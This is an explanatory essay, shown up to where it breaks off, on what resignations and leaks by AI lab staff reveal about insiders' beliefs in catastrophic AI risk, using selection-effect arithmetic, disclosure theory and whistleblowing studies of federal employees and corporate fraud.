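# What Departures and Leaks Show About AI Lab Insiders' Beliefs on Catastrophic Risk

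## What departures and leaks are taken to show about lab staff

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and their staff see those models, and the plans for the next ones, before anyone else. Governments, investors and a good part of the public are therefore interested in what staff think about catastrophic risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale). There is no census of those views, and most of what outsiders know comes from two sources. One is insiders, meaning current or former employees and executives of these companies, who resigned with a public explanation or spoke up while still employed. The other is internal documents that leaked or surfaced in court.

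Many people quickly infer from frightened-sounding resignations and leaks that the people building AI must expect a disaster. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a post on X that drew more than 100 million views. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he wrote in the post that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

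One person wrote that sentence about thousands of colleagues. News outlets then varied the number of believers. The Semafor piece by Chivers (2026), *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, has a plural in its headline and a single resignation in its text. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, asked why anyone would race toward a technology that "its own builders" believe could destroy us. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, was more careful and wrote for the Associated Press that "some working on AI development" hold the belief. "Some" is certainly true. Whether "the people building AI" is true depends on what typical employees and executives think, and a resignation post is a strange instrument for measuring that. (Whether the insiders are right about the danger is a separate matter.)

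### Which people, and how many

The companies are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build strong models. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which drew on the company's registration filing. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 in July, according to *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart for the news site The Information. That figure is probably low by now, since OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a March Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). The latest figure for Google DeepMind is 5,600, from September 2025 (Woo, 2025, *Google DeepMind*). These figures add up to about 15,000 people, or nearer 19,000 if OpenAI met its target.

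Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its current staff joined after that. Its employees in 2023 and 2024 were a much smaller group, and perhaps a different sort of group, so their beliefs may not match those of the people who work there today.

Lab staff are also not all researchers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Epoch notes that job postings reflect whom a company wants to hire, not whom it already employs. Still, a typical employee of an AI company might well be a recent hire who works in sales and has never tried to estimate the probability of human extinction.

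Another count covers only technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the data firm Zeki tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles across 10 AI companies. Zeki excludes managers, executives, interns, customer-facing workers and non-technical staff, and its total may be too low because it relies on public information.

Safety staff are a small fraction of any of these totals. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, Olson (2026) estimated that four labs had about 373 full-time staff focused on making AI safe, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the entire field of technical AI safety research at about 600 full-time workers.

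Many of the well-known warnings come from safety researchers, who are a small share of lab staff. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, worked on its safeguards team. Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon and still works at Anthropic, leads its Alignment Science team, which studies how to make models do what people intend. People who think the danger is negligible rarely apply for jobs reducing it, so one would expect safety researchers to be more worried than their colleagues even if every employee could speak freely. Coxon is an exception, since SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) placed him on the pretraining team, which handles the first stage of building a model.

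Executives are few enough that one could in principle go through them by name. Palazzolo's chart shows a little over 30 people with power at OpenAI, and Woo's shows 24 running Google DeepMind. Many of them speak in public all the time, so the bigger problem is that nobody knows how candid they are.

Some insiders have left their company (leavers), while others still work there (stayers). Leavers can be scarce. By Zeki's figures, in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 research and engineering staff for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. People also leave for ordinary reasons. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from rivals, falling morale and the appeal of stock in companies about to go public. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so they were still building AI.

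A claim about what insiders believe needs to specify the whole group from which the observed cases come. Even if all 373 safety staff in Olson's count thought catastrophe likely, that would not show what the other 96.6% of the workforce believed.

### Four things that pass for "belief"

Even with the group settled, "believe" covers at least four different things.

The most talked-about measure is p(doom), researchers' half-joking term for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to a catastrophe. Among the figures Axios collected, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, gives 10% to 20%, Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

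Most of these numbers aren't comparable. Amodei's outcome might include many outcomes short of extinction, and Hubinger's estimate has a deadline. Axios gives Hinton's figure as the chance of human extinction, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives it as the odds of an "AI-driven catastrophe". Other statements are conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. That is an alarming thing for a board member to write, but it isn't a p(doom), which would also depend on how likely the condition is. Someone who thinks the condition is 25% likely, and loss of control 80% likely if it is met, would put the chance of losing control this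 way at 20%.

Saying that AI could kill everyone is also different from expecting it to. A person with a p(doom) of 2%, 10% or 60% can truthfully say that it could, but the person at 10% thinks the catastrophe is nine times as likely not to happen as to happen. The public usually infers from such quotations that the speakers expect catastrophe, which few of them have claimed.

Two colleagues with the same p(doom) can differ enormously in how much they worry day to day, because of temperament or because one of them thinks their own work lowers the risk. Axios observed that a 10% p(doom) inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost no one would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Outsiders who hear the number tend to assume that insiders feel the dread they would feel themselves.

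Third, a departure can express a judgement of the employer's conduct. Coxon, whose resignation was the most widely read in the industry's history, was very frightened of the technology but had little to report against Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared what the pressure to race would do later. By contrast, Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that Alex Turner left DeepMind's safety team in June, citing Google's deal to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. That reason is a judgement of Google's conduct and includes no estimate of the chance of catastrophe, so it would be a mistake to count Turner as a safety researcher who quit over doom.

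The last of these, support for slowing down, is a view about policy, and employees can hold it without leaving. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown while still running the company's research. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that OpenAI reported on the same day 3.1 workdays of labour by AI agents for every human workday. An employee with a high p(doom) may also not support a slowdown, preferring that their own company build the technology before a less careful one does.

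Lab employees who think catastrophe is more likely aren't necessarily more anxious, more critical of their employer or more supportive of a slowdown. In a hypothetical example, Maya, an engineer, puts her p(doom) at 15%. She sleeps well, thinks her company is the most careful in the business, and opposes a slowdown because she expects rivals to ignore it. Her colleague Tom puts his at 1%, but he is anxious most days, thinks the company broke its promises about testing, and has signed a petition to slow the whole industry. When Tom resigns with an angry post, newspapers report that an insider fears catastrophe, although Maya, who gets no coverage, thinks it is 15 times as likely as he does.

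### Why the people one hears from differ from the rest

Tom and Maya illustrate a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the thing we want to measure affects what we get to observe. Product reviews are a common example. Suppose 1,000 people buy a kettle. It breaks for 50 of them, and 20 of those 50 are angry enough to write a one-star review. Another 100 love it, and 20 of them write glowing reviews. The remaining 850 have a kettle that works and little to say about it, and 17 of them write reviews. The product page now shows 57 reviews, and 35% of them report a broken kettle, though only 5% of the kettles broke. Even though every reviewer told the truth, a shopper who reads the page as a poll of buyers will overestimate the breakage rate by a factor of seven.

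Resignations work in a similar way. Employees who think AI may end the world have a reason to quit and to tell people why, but those who think the risk is small have no reason to announce it, and a post saying so would probably not spread far. This skews the visible sample towards worried employees.

Financial pressure works in the opposite direction, because employees with stock at stake have a reason to keep quiet. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested (become his to keep). Most people would find two months an easy wait, and a worried colleague with far more stock on the way has a strong motive to stay and say nothing. We can't tell by reasoning alone which pressure is stronger, or whether the balance is the same at every company.

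Public attention also affects which departures become widely known. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views. Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, which Lichtenberg says made a nearly identical complaint, drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to timing, because by September 2026 Americans had turned against data centres and were more willing to think badly of the industry. Another part may be what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, but it can make agreement look much wider than it is. The number of views doesn't show how many of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him.

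### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to treat people who leave AI labs as typical of lab staff. Also, only some of those who leave talk about catastrophe, and some of those, like Turner, are objecting to something else.

It would also be a mistake to dismiss the evidence entirely because of these problems. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or "fear marketing", a way of making Anthropic's product sound powerful in the weeks before the company sold shares to the public. The suspicion of marketing has some basis, because employees who own stock gain if investors are impressed, but they can still sincerely believe what they say. The suspicion applies much less to people who have left. Coxon gave up his Anthropic stock and pointed out that he had nothing left to gain from the company's valuation, although he still owns shares in OpenAI.

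Insiders who speak out can provide useful evidence even if they don't represent lab staff as a whole. Twenty angry reviews can't show what share of kettles break, but if they all describe the same cracked hinge, the hinge is probably bad. Similarly, public statements from a few dozen insiders establish that some well-informed people fear a catastrophe, and they often include reasons and facts that others can check. The statements establish a minimum number of worried staff, but not a maximum. The fact that the leavers are unusual is no evidence that everyone who stayed is calm, though people who dismiss the leavers tend to assume so. Those who have stayed and kept silent may be calm, or a great many of them may share Coxon's fears and stay because they think they can do more good inside, or because of the stock.

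## A model of who is heard

An employee's silence is consistent with almost any theory of what lab staff believe, so arguments about silent employees rarely settle anything. A model helps by splitting the path from a private opinion to a news story into steps and assigning a number to each.

An employee forms a view of catastrophic risk, leaves the company or stays, and speaks publicly or keeps quiet. Journalists and social media users then spread any statement or ignore it. Worried employees may be more likely than unworried ones to leave, to speak, and to have their statements spread, and the distortions from each step multiply.

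### How 20% of staff become 88% of speakers

A hypothetical AI company has 1,000 staff, 200 of whom are worried, meaning that their p(doom) is above 10%. In a year, 15% of the worried staff and 10% of the rest leave. Most leavers, worried or not, say nothing in public about catastrophe, but 10% of the worried leavers explain their fears and 0.5% of the other leavers say that the risk is small.

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
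|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Leave during the year | 30 | 80 | 27% |
| Leave and speak publicly | 3 | 0.4 | 88% |

Four in five people at this company aren't worried, but someone judging only by the speakers would conclude that nearly everyone is. Quitting adds little to this error. Of the 110 people who leave, 27% are worried, so interviewing all of them would give roughly the right impression. Most of the error arises because about 107 of them say nothing.

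There is a shorter way to get the same answer, using odds (the number of worried people divided by the number of unworried people, which here is 200/800, or 0.25):

odds of worry among those heard = odds of worry among all staff × selection ratio

The selection ratio is how many times more likely the public is to hear from a worried employee than from an unworried one. In a given year, a worried employee has a 15% × 10% = 1.5% chance of leaving and speaking, and an unworried employee has a 10% × 0.5% = 0.05% chance. The selection ratio is 30, the product of a factor of 1.5 for leaving and a factor of 20 for speaking. If 20% of employees are worried, the odds that an employee is worried are 0.25 to 1. Multiplying these by 30 gives odds of 7.5 to 1, so 88% of those who leave and speak are worried. This calculation is a version of Bayes' rule and is exact for any numbers, as long as "worried"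 has the same definition throughout.

The example so far leaves out media coverage. If news outlets cover half of the worried statements and a tenth of the reassuring ones, the selection ratio rises fivefold, to 150, and 97% of the leavers their readers hear about are worried.

The 0.4 in the table is the average number of unworried leavers who speak each year. With 80 unworried leavers who each have a 0.5% chance of speaking, there is a 67% chance that none of them does. So in two years out of three, every leaver who speaks about the risk will be worried. This unanimity, which readers tend to find persuasive, is the normal result even though most people at the company aren't worried.

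Worry also comes in degrees. Suppose 20 of the 200 worried employees are very worried, and each of them has a 10% chance of leaving and speaking in a given year, while the other 180 each have a chance of about 0.55%. That still produces three worried speakers a year, but two of them come from the most worried 2% of the staff, whose p(doom) wouldn't be typical even of their worried colleagues.

Stayers who speak in public are selected differently and have their own selection ratio. A company's press office helps decide which employees give interviews and keynote talks, and it is unlikely to favour people who expect its AI to cause human extinction. The selection ratio for these appearances could easily be below 1, which would make staff look calmer than they are. Combining resignation posts with conference talks mixes two opposite biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

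### Running the formula backwards

Outsiders can see the speakers and want to know about the staff, so they have to divide by the selection ratio, whereas the example multiplied by it.

Suppose that 88% of the insiders who speak about catastrophic risk are worried, which is odds of 7.5. If the selection ratio is 10, the odds among all staff are 0.75, so 43% of staff are worried. With the same speakers saying the same things, the share of worried staff would be 20% if the ratio were 30, and 7% if it were 100.

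The selection ratio depends heavily on how often unworried leavers say they are unworried, which hardly anyone thinks about. In the example, the chance was 0.5%. Raising it to 1.5% lowers the ratio to 10, while lowering it to 0.15% raises the ratio to 100. This is uncomfortable because both ratios sound reasonable, and the difference in behavior behind them would be hard to notice. In a company with 80 unworried leavers a year, it is the difference between roughly one "I'm leaving, and I think AI will be fine" post every year and one every eight years.

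The ratio probably also differs between companies and from year to year, since a scandal or a share sale would affect worried and unworried staff differently. Studies of how often employees elsewhere report what they see suggest plausible values, and some ways of estimating the share of worried staff depend less on guessing the ratio. Reading more resignation posts, or reading them more carefully, does not help, because the posts contain no information about the people who didn't write one.

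### One leak in a company of thousands

A further problem with leaks is that it takes only one person to produce one. Suppose each employee has a 0.1% chance of leaking something in a given year. The chance of at least one leaker that year is then 63% in a company of 1,000 people and 99% in a company of 5,000. On these assumptions, Anthropic's growth since the end of 2024 would have raised its yearly chance of a leak from 61% to over 99%, even if nobody had become more worried or less loyal.

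If each of N people independently has a probability p of acting, the probability that nobody acts is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this formula to describe a more general problem. Several people could each publish a dangerous secret, and each wants to publish only if that would be good for everyone. Each estimates the benefit with some random error. If publishing is harmful, it will still happen if one of them overestimates the benefit by enough. In one version of the model, a person acting alone has about a 16% chance of making this mistake, and the chance that at least one of four people makes it is about 50%.

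Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the outcome depends only on the highest estimate in the group, not on the average, which would usually be quite accurate. In one of their examples, the more journalists know a secret, the more likely one of them is to print it.

Leakers at AI companies are in the same position. The person who leaks is likely to be among the most extreme employees in how much good they think a leak would do, how angry they are, or how little they fear the consequences. The extremes get further from the average as a company grows. If an attitude follows a bell curve, the most extreme of 10 people will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the most extreme of 1,000 about 3.2.

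A leak is some evidence of what staff believe, but it is weaker evidence at a larger company. Compare a calm company, where 5% of staff are worried, with a worried one, where 50% are. Assume that each worried employee has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year and that nobody else leaks. If both companies have 1,000 staff, the chance of at least one leaker is 22% at the calm company and 92% at the worried one, so hearing of a leak should make an outsider think it considerably more likely that the company is a worried one. If each has 5,000 staff, the chances are 71% and almost 100%, so hearing of a leak barely helps an outsider tell which kind of company it is. The number of leakers would be much more useful, since the worried company of 5,000 would average 12 or 13 a year and the calm one only about one.

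Even a count can mislead, because employees don't decide to leave or leak independently. They talk to one another and react to the same events. If a company fires a popular manager, everyone may become more likely to leak that week, and five leaks may reflect one grievance rather than five separate judgements about AI.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in such situations hold back more than their own judgement suggests, which they call a principle of conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes that unilateral action usually does harm, and points to the original paper's concession that history does not support its principle. That seems a fair objection to the advice, but it does not change the arithmetic, because even a brave and useful leak can be the decision of one employee out of 5,000.

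### What leaving does to the people who stay

If worried people quit more often, the worried share of the remaining staff falls, but very slowly at the rates in the worked example. After one year, 170 of the 890 remaining employees are worried, which is 19% instead of 20%. Five years at those rates, with no hiring, would bring the share down only to 16%. Departures have a larger effect under three well-known theories, which differ on its direction.

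The oldest model comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and so gives voice more of a chance. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. When the most demanding parents take their children out of a declining public school, for example, the school loses the parents who would have complained the loudest. This suggests that when the staff who care most about safety leave an AI lab, the remaining staff will object less.

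But Hirschman also saw that leaving an organization doesn't always protect people from the harm it does. A parent can escape a bad school by changing schools, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. In such cases, a loyal member may feel less able to leave as things get worse, because they think someone has to stay to prevent the worst. Human extinction is an extreme example, since quitting an AI lab gives no protection from it. On this version of the theory, many of the most worried employees would stay and argue in internal meetings and documents. Outsiders would see little sign of disagreement, even if there was a lot of it inside the company.

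According to the psychologist Benjamin Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition theory, organisations attract people similar to those already there, select similar people from the applicants, and lose those who don't fit, so their staff become more alike over time (summarised in Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*).

Whether an AI lab's leavers are more worried than its stayers depends on who the misfits are. At a company where most people think talk of extinction is silly, the worried employees are the misfits, so the leavers will be more worried than the stayers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and made safety their new company's stated purpose, so the misfits there might well be engineers who find the subject overblown. If so, Anthropic's leavers would be less worried than its stayers. Those engineers would probably cite a better offer and never mention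 catastrophe, so the public wouldn't hear their views on it.

Studies give Schneider's theory mixed support. *Personality and organizations*, by Schneider, Smith and colleagues, tested it on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that managers within an organisation tended to have similar personalities. In a sample that large, however, even a small tendency would be statistically significant, and the finding doesn't show how the similarity came about. *Do People Make the Place?* tested the attraction stage on people choosing between job offers from the same two organisations. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* tested the last stage, attrition, and found no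 relationship between how similar people were and whether they left.

Some direct evidence therefore counts against the claim that misfits leave, which is the part of the theory that matters most for interpreting resignations. All of these studies measured personality or motivation, so they can't settle whether beliefs about AI sort people more strongly than temperament does. Beliefs might, because at a lab they bear on whether the job is worth doing at all.

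Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, proposed a more dramatic mechanism in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of those left. Yudkowsky suggested that something similar happens when a cult's prophecy fails. The most sceptical members leave, and they were the ones holding the fanatics back. The remaining members then talk mainly to people who agree with them, and become more extreme. In his account, departures change who is in the group, and the change in company then alters the beliefs of those who stay.

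This effect could push discussions at an AI lab in either direction. They may drift towards confidence if worried staff leave after a quarrel over safety, or towards alarm if sceptics about catastrophe leave. The metaphor fits both outcomes equally well, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. The evidence for it is also thin. Yudkowsky offers anecdotes about the followers of Ayn Rand, a mailing list and a flying-saucer group, and the classic account of that last group, *When Prophecy Fails*, is disputed.

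Even where evaporative cooling happens, it may change a group's average belief without changing the typical member's. Take ten colleagues whose p(doom)s are 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 60%. When the person at 60% quits, the average falls from 12.8% to 7.6%, but the median, or middle value, stays at 5%. We would learn little from that departure about what a typical employee in the group believes, unless later discussions changed the others' minds.

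Hiring may well matter more than any of this. Suppose half of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 were worried, all 940 have stayed, and 10% of the roughly 4,360 people who joined later are worried. The share of worried staff would have dropped from 50% to 17%. Only the headcounts are real, and I made up the other numbers, but at a company growing that fast, the beliefs of current staff depend mostly on who was hired.

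### Worry that never comes out

Several filters lower the selection ratio by making worried employees harder to hear from. One is money, as for Coxon's colleagues with unvested stock. Another is staying in order to have influence, which Hirschman described.

Suppose that worried staff in the worked example leave at 5% a year instead of 15%, because they believe they can do more good inside. They are now half as likely to leave as their colleagues. If those who leave speak at the same rate as before, the selection ratio falls from 30 to 10. An outsider who sees that 88% of speakers are worried should then conclude that 43% of staff are, rather than 20%. Staying for influence also tends to keep people quiet, because they need their managers' trust, and few managers trust someone who criticises the company in newspapers. Some speak publicly anyway, as Evan Hubinger did in backing Coxon. Some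 people who say they stay for influence may really stay for the salary, but this doesn't matter for counting beliefs, because both groups are worried and hard to hear from.

Fear of retaliation mainly affects whether insiders speak. An employee may lose their job for criticising the company, and a leaver may lose a reference or the next job. Many leavers want to work for a rival lab, as most of those who left DeepMind did, and a reputation for going to the press could hurt their chances in such a small field. Leavers who are not worried and post about how well everything is going do not face this risk.

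Employment and severance contracts can also limit what insiders say. A non-disparagement clause, which forbids someone to criticise the company, affects almost only people who have criticisms. A confidentiality clause, which forbids them to reveal internal information, covers everyone but matters most to employees who are worried by something they saw at work. They can say that they are afraid but not why. The people who do speak will therefore probably rely mostly on arguments that were already public, and their posts will probably sound vague. Readers may conclude from this that they had nothing concrete to report, when a contract may have stopped them from reporting it.

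If nearly all the leavers who speak are worried, then either a large share of staff are worried or worried leavers are much more likely to be heard. Someone who thinks fear and contracts have silenced enough worried staff to bring the selection ratio down to 1 has to conclude that 88% of the staff in the example are worried. That could be true of some team, but it is a bold claim about a company where a large part of the workforce sells software. If few staff are worried, the selection ratio must be high, and anyone who holds that view has to explain why stock, loyalty and contracts don't bring it down.

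### When silence means something

Nearly all employees say nothing. Economists have a famous argument that silence should count as bad news. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who knows a product's quality and may conceal facts but not lie, perhaps because the law forbids false advertising.

In a simple example, ten sellers have cars graded from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), one at each grade, and each seller can prove the grade at no cost. The seller of the 10 will do so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at best a 9, so the seller of the 9 has a reason to disclose too, to avoid being taken for the seller of a worse car. The same reasoning applies to the 8 and each lower grade, until only the seller of the 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing. Buyers can therefore assume that any silent seller has the worst car. In Milgrom's model, the salesman discloses everything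 because the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld.

By that reasoning, a lab employee who won't say that AI is safe must think that it isn't. But the argument works only if sellers lose nothing by disclosing and buyers can tell when a seller is withholding something. If buyers can't tell whether a seller has any information, a seller with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. Neither condition holds for lab employees. They can lose a great deal by speaking, and nobody can distinguish a silent employee who is hiding a p(doom) of 40% from one who has never thought about it.

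In the worked example, after 3 worried people and 0.4 unworried people have spoken, 197 of the remaining 996.6 are worried. That is 19.8%, compared with 20% at the start. An employee's public silence should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of whether that employee is worried.

Silence is informative when someone who held the view would very probably have said so. Suppose the company runs an anonymous poll that asks staff to tick a box if their p(doom) is above 10%. If 90% of the worried staff tick it and nobody else does, only 20 of the 820 people who leave it blank are worried, or 2.4%, so a blank box is good evidence that someone isn't worried. An outside auditor's silence would be similarly reassuring if the auditor had seen everything and had a legal duty to report dangerous practices.

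Companies come closer to meeting Milgrom's conditions than their employees do. If outsiders knew that a lab had polled its staff on catastrophic risk, and publishing the results would cost it nothing, a refusal to publish would suggest that the results were bad. The refusal would be weaker evidence if publishing had costs, such as lawsuits or a falling share price, because a company with fairly ordinary results might also keep them private. If outsiders didn't know about the poll, they couldn't infer anything from the lab's silence.

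Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, so the salesman picks the most favourable ones. Resignation posts and company press releases also have room for only a few points, so we would expect each to contain its writer's strongest material and leave out duller facts.

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) makes the broader point that a listener has to consider how the speaker chose what to report. A coin is equally likely to favour heads, landing heads two times in three, or to favour tails by the same margin. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. What is the chance that the coin favours heads?

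The answer depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker picked those three flips in advance and would have reported them however they landed, the chance that the coin favors heads is 89%. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 6%. If the speaker looks for three heads and reports them whenever there are at least three, the chance is 59%, barely better than a guess. News reports about three frightened insiders usually resemble this last case. A reporter who sets out to find three worried people at a company of 5,000 will nearly always succeed, and would also have succeeded at a company where far fewer people were worried.

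Courts deal with filtered evidence by hearing two sides, on the theory that at least one of them has a motive to bring up each relevant fact. Yudkowsky thinks this works fairly well when there are only two possible answers. The public argument over AI labs has roughly two sides, with companies offering reassurance and critics raising alarm. But the question of what typical staff believe has many possible answers, and neither side has much reason to quote an engineer who would put the risk of catastrophe at 2% if asked and who stays in the job.

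A selection ratio needs evidence, whether it is 10 or 1,000. Without evidence, someone could pick a ratio high enough to dismiss whatever testimony they dislike. At a ratio of 1,000, fewer than 1% of staff would be worried even if 88% of speakers were, and every future resignation could be dismissed the same way. Yudkowsky warned against dismissing any unwelcome argument on the grounds that somebody selected it.

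## Who reports, who quits and who stays silent in other organisations

Some studies of other workplaces cover people who stayed silent as well as those who spoke out, because the researchers questioned both groups or found a way to estimate what the silent people were hiding. These studies deal with fraud, waste and bad employers, which are very different from human extinction, but they give some idea of how much can be missed by hearing only from people who speak out.

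### Federal employees who saw wrongdoing

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears civil servants' appeals, has surveyed federal staff about wrongdoing since 1980. It asks a large sample of employees whether they personally saw illegal or wasteful activity in the past 12 months and, if so, whom they told. The survey therefore collects the same information from people who told nobody as from people who called a newspaper, which the evidence from AI labs lacks.

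The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compares a 1992 survey (13,432 respondents, a 64% response rate) with a 2010 survey (about 42,000 respondents, 58%). The share of respondents who had seen wrongdoing fell from 17.7% to 11.1%. The table shows whom these observers told. They could name more than one recipient.

| Whom observers told | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39.8% | 35.0% |
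| A co-worker | 37.1% | 35.9% |
| Their immediate supervisor | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| The agency's Inspector General | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Congress | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| The news media | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Out of every 10,000 federal employees in 2010, about 1,110 saw wrongdoing. Roughly 720 of them told somebody, 370 told their supervisor, and seven told a journalist. Anyone who relied on newspapers would have missed more than 99% of those who saw wrongdoing, even though most of them had told someone.

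*Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993), by the Merit Systems Protection Board, found that in 1992 half of the federal employees who had seen wrongdoing had reported it to someone other than family, friends or co-workers, up from 30% in 1983. The Board thought that a 1989 law protecting whistleblowers and a more open style of management might explain the rise, but it couldn't test either explanation. Since the reporting rate changed this much in nine years within one organisation, a rate measured at one AI lab in 2024 might be badly out of date by 2026.

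People also seem to overestimate how likely they are to report wrongdoing. In the 1992 survey, 69% of all employees surveyed thought they would be at least somewhat likely to blow the whistle on their own supervisor, and 92% on a contractor. Of those who had seen wrongdoing, 50% had reported it. These questions don't match perfectly, but we should probably be similarly skeptical when a lab employee promises to speak up if things get bad.

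### Why observers kept quiet

In 1992, 59% of the silent observers said one reason they didn't report was that nothing would be done, 33% feared retaliation and 15% lacked evidence. Only about 6% thought the activity wasn't serious enough to report. The belief that reporting is useless was also the leading reason in 1983, cited by 53% of employees who hadn't reported misconduct, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress.

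Their fear had some basis. Among employees whom others had identified as the source of a report, 37% in 1992 and 36% in 2010 said that managers had punished or threatened them for it. The most common punishments were mild, such as poor appraisals or being treated coldly, but more people in 2010 than in 1992 said that their agency had fired them. The Merit Systems Protection Board found this odd, because a sample of current employees should include people who were fired only if they got their job back or found another. The surveys therefore include almost nobody who reported wrongdoing and then left, whereas the best-known evidence about AI labs comes from people who left.

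Reporters and non-reporters were fairly similar, though reporters knew somewhat more about their legal rights. Observers who believed those rights would help them were more likely to report only if they also knew the rights very well. The type of wrongdoing mattered more. In 1992, 78% of those who saw a danger to public health or safety reported it, as did 78% of those who saw bribery, compared with 35% of those who saw someone use an official position for personal benefit.

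Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, management scholars who have studied whistleblowing since the 1980s, partly with the Board's data, similarly found little support in their reviews of the research for the stereotype of the whistleblower as an embittered misfit. People who report wrongdoing tend, if anything, to be fairly senior and good at their jobs, and the situation usually predicts reporting better than personality does. These findings suggest that people who write resignation posts don't speak out merely because they are cranks, but not that their opinions are typical.

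### Who exposes corporate fraud

Federal surveys count people who saw wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) instead started with frauds that became public and asked who had revealed each one. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the US between 1996 and 2004, kept only large companies, and removed suits that looked frivolous. That left 216 alleged frauds, and they read about 800 news articles on each.

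Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). The media exposed 13%, but their share rises to 24% when frauds with larger fines and settlements are given more weight, which suggests that journalists concentrate on the biggest cases.

The person the public remembers wasn't always the one who first made the problem public. The best-known whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is Sherron Watkins, an employee. Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with breaking the story, because it was already coming out when Watkins's information reached the public.

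Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under US law, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so these rewards are more likely in that industry, and employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds, compared with 14% of frauds in other industries. The successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average, so the comparison tests the effect of very large rewards. Healthcare may also differ from other industries in other ways, though the result held up when the economists controlled for several of them.

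At AI labs, unvested stock pulls the other way, and nobody pays a bounty for an honest p(doom).

In 45% of the fraud cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous. Among those who gave their names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. This is more than double the federal rate of reprisal, perhaps because exposing a fraud that sinks the share price is a bigger step than telling a supervisor about wasted money.

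All 216 frauds had come to light, however, so this study could show who found them but could not show how many nobody found.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse uncovered

The same three economists later found a clever way to estimate the missing number. The difficulty is that the rate of exposed fraud is a product of two unknowns:

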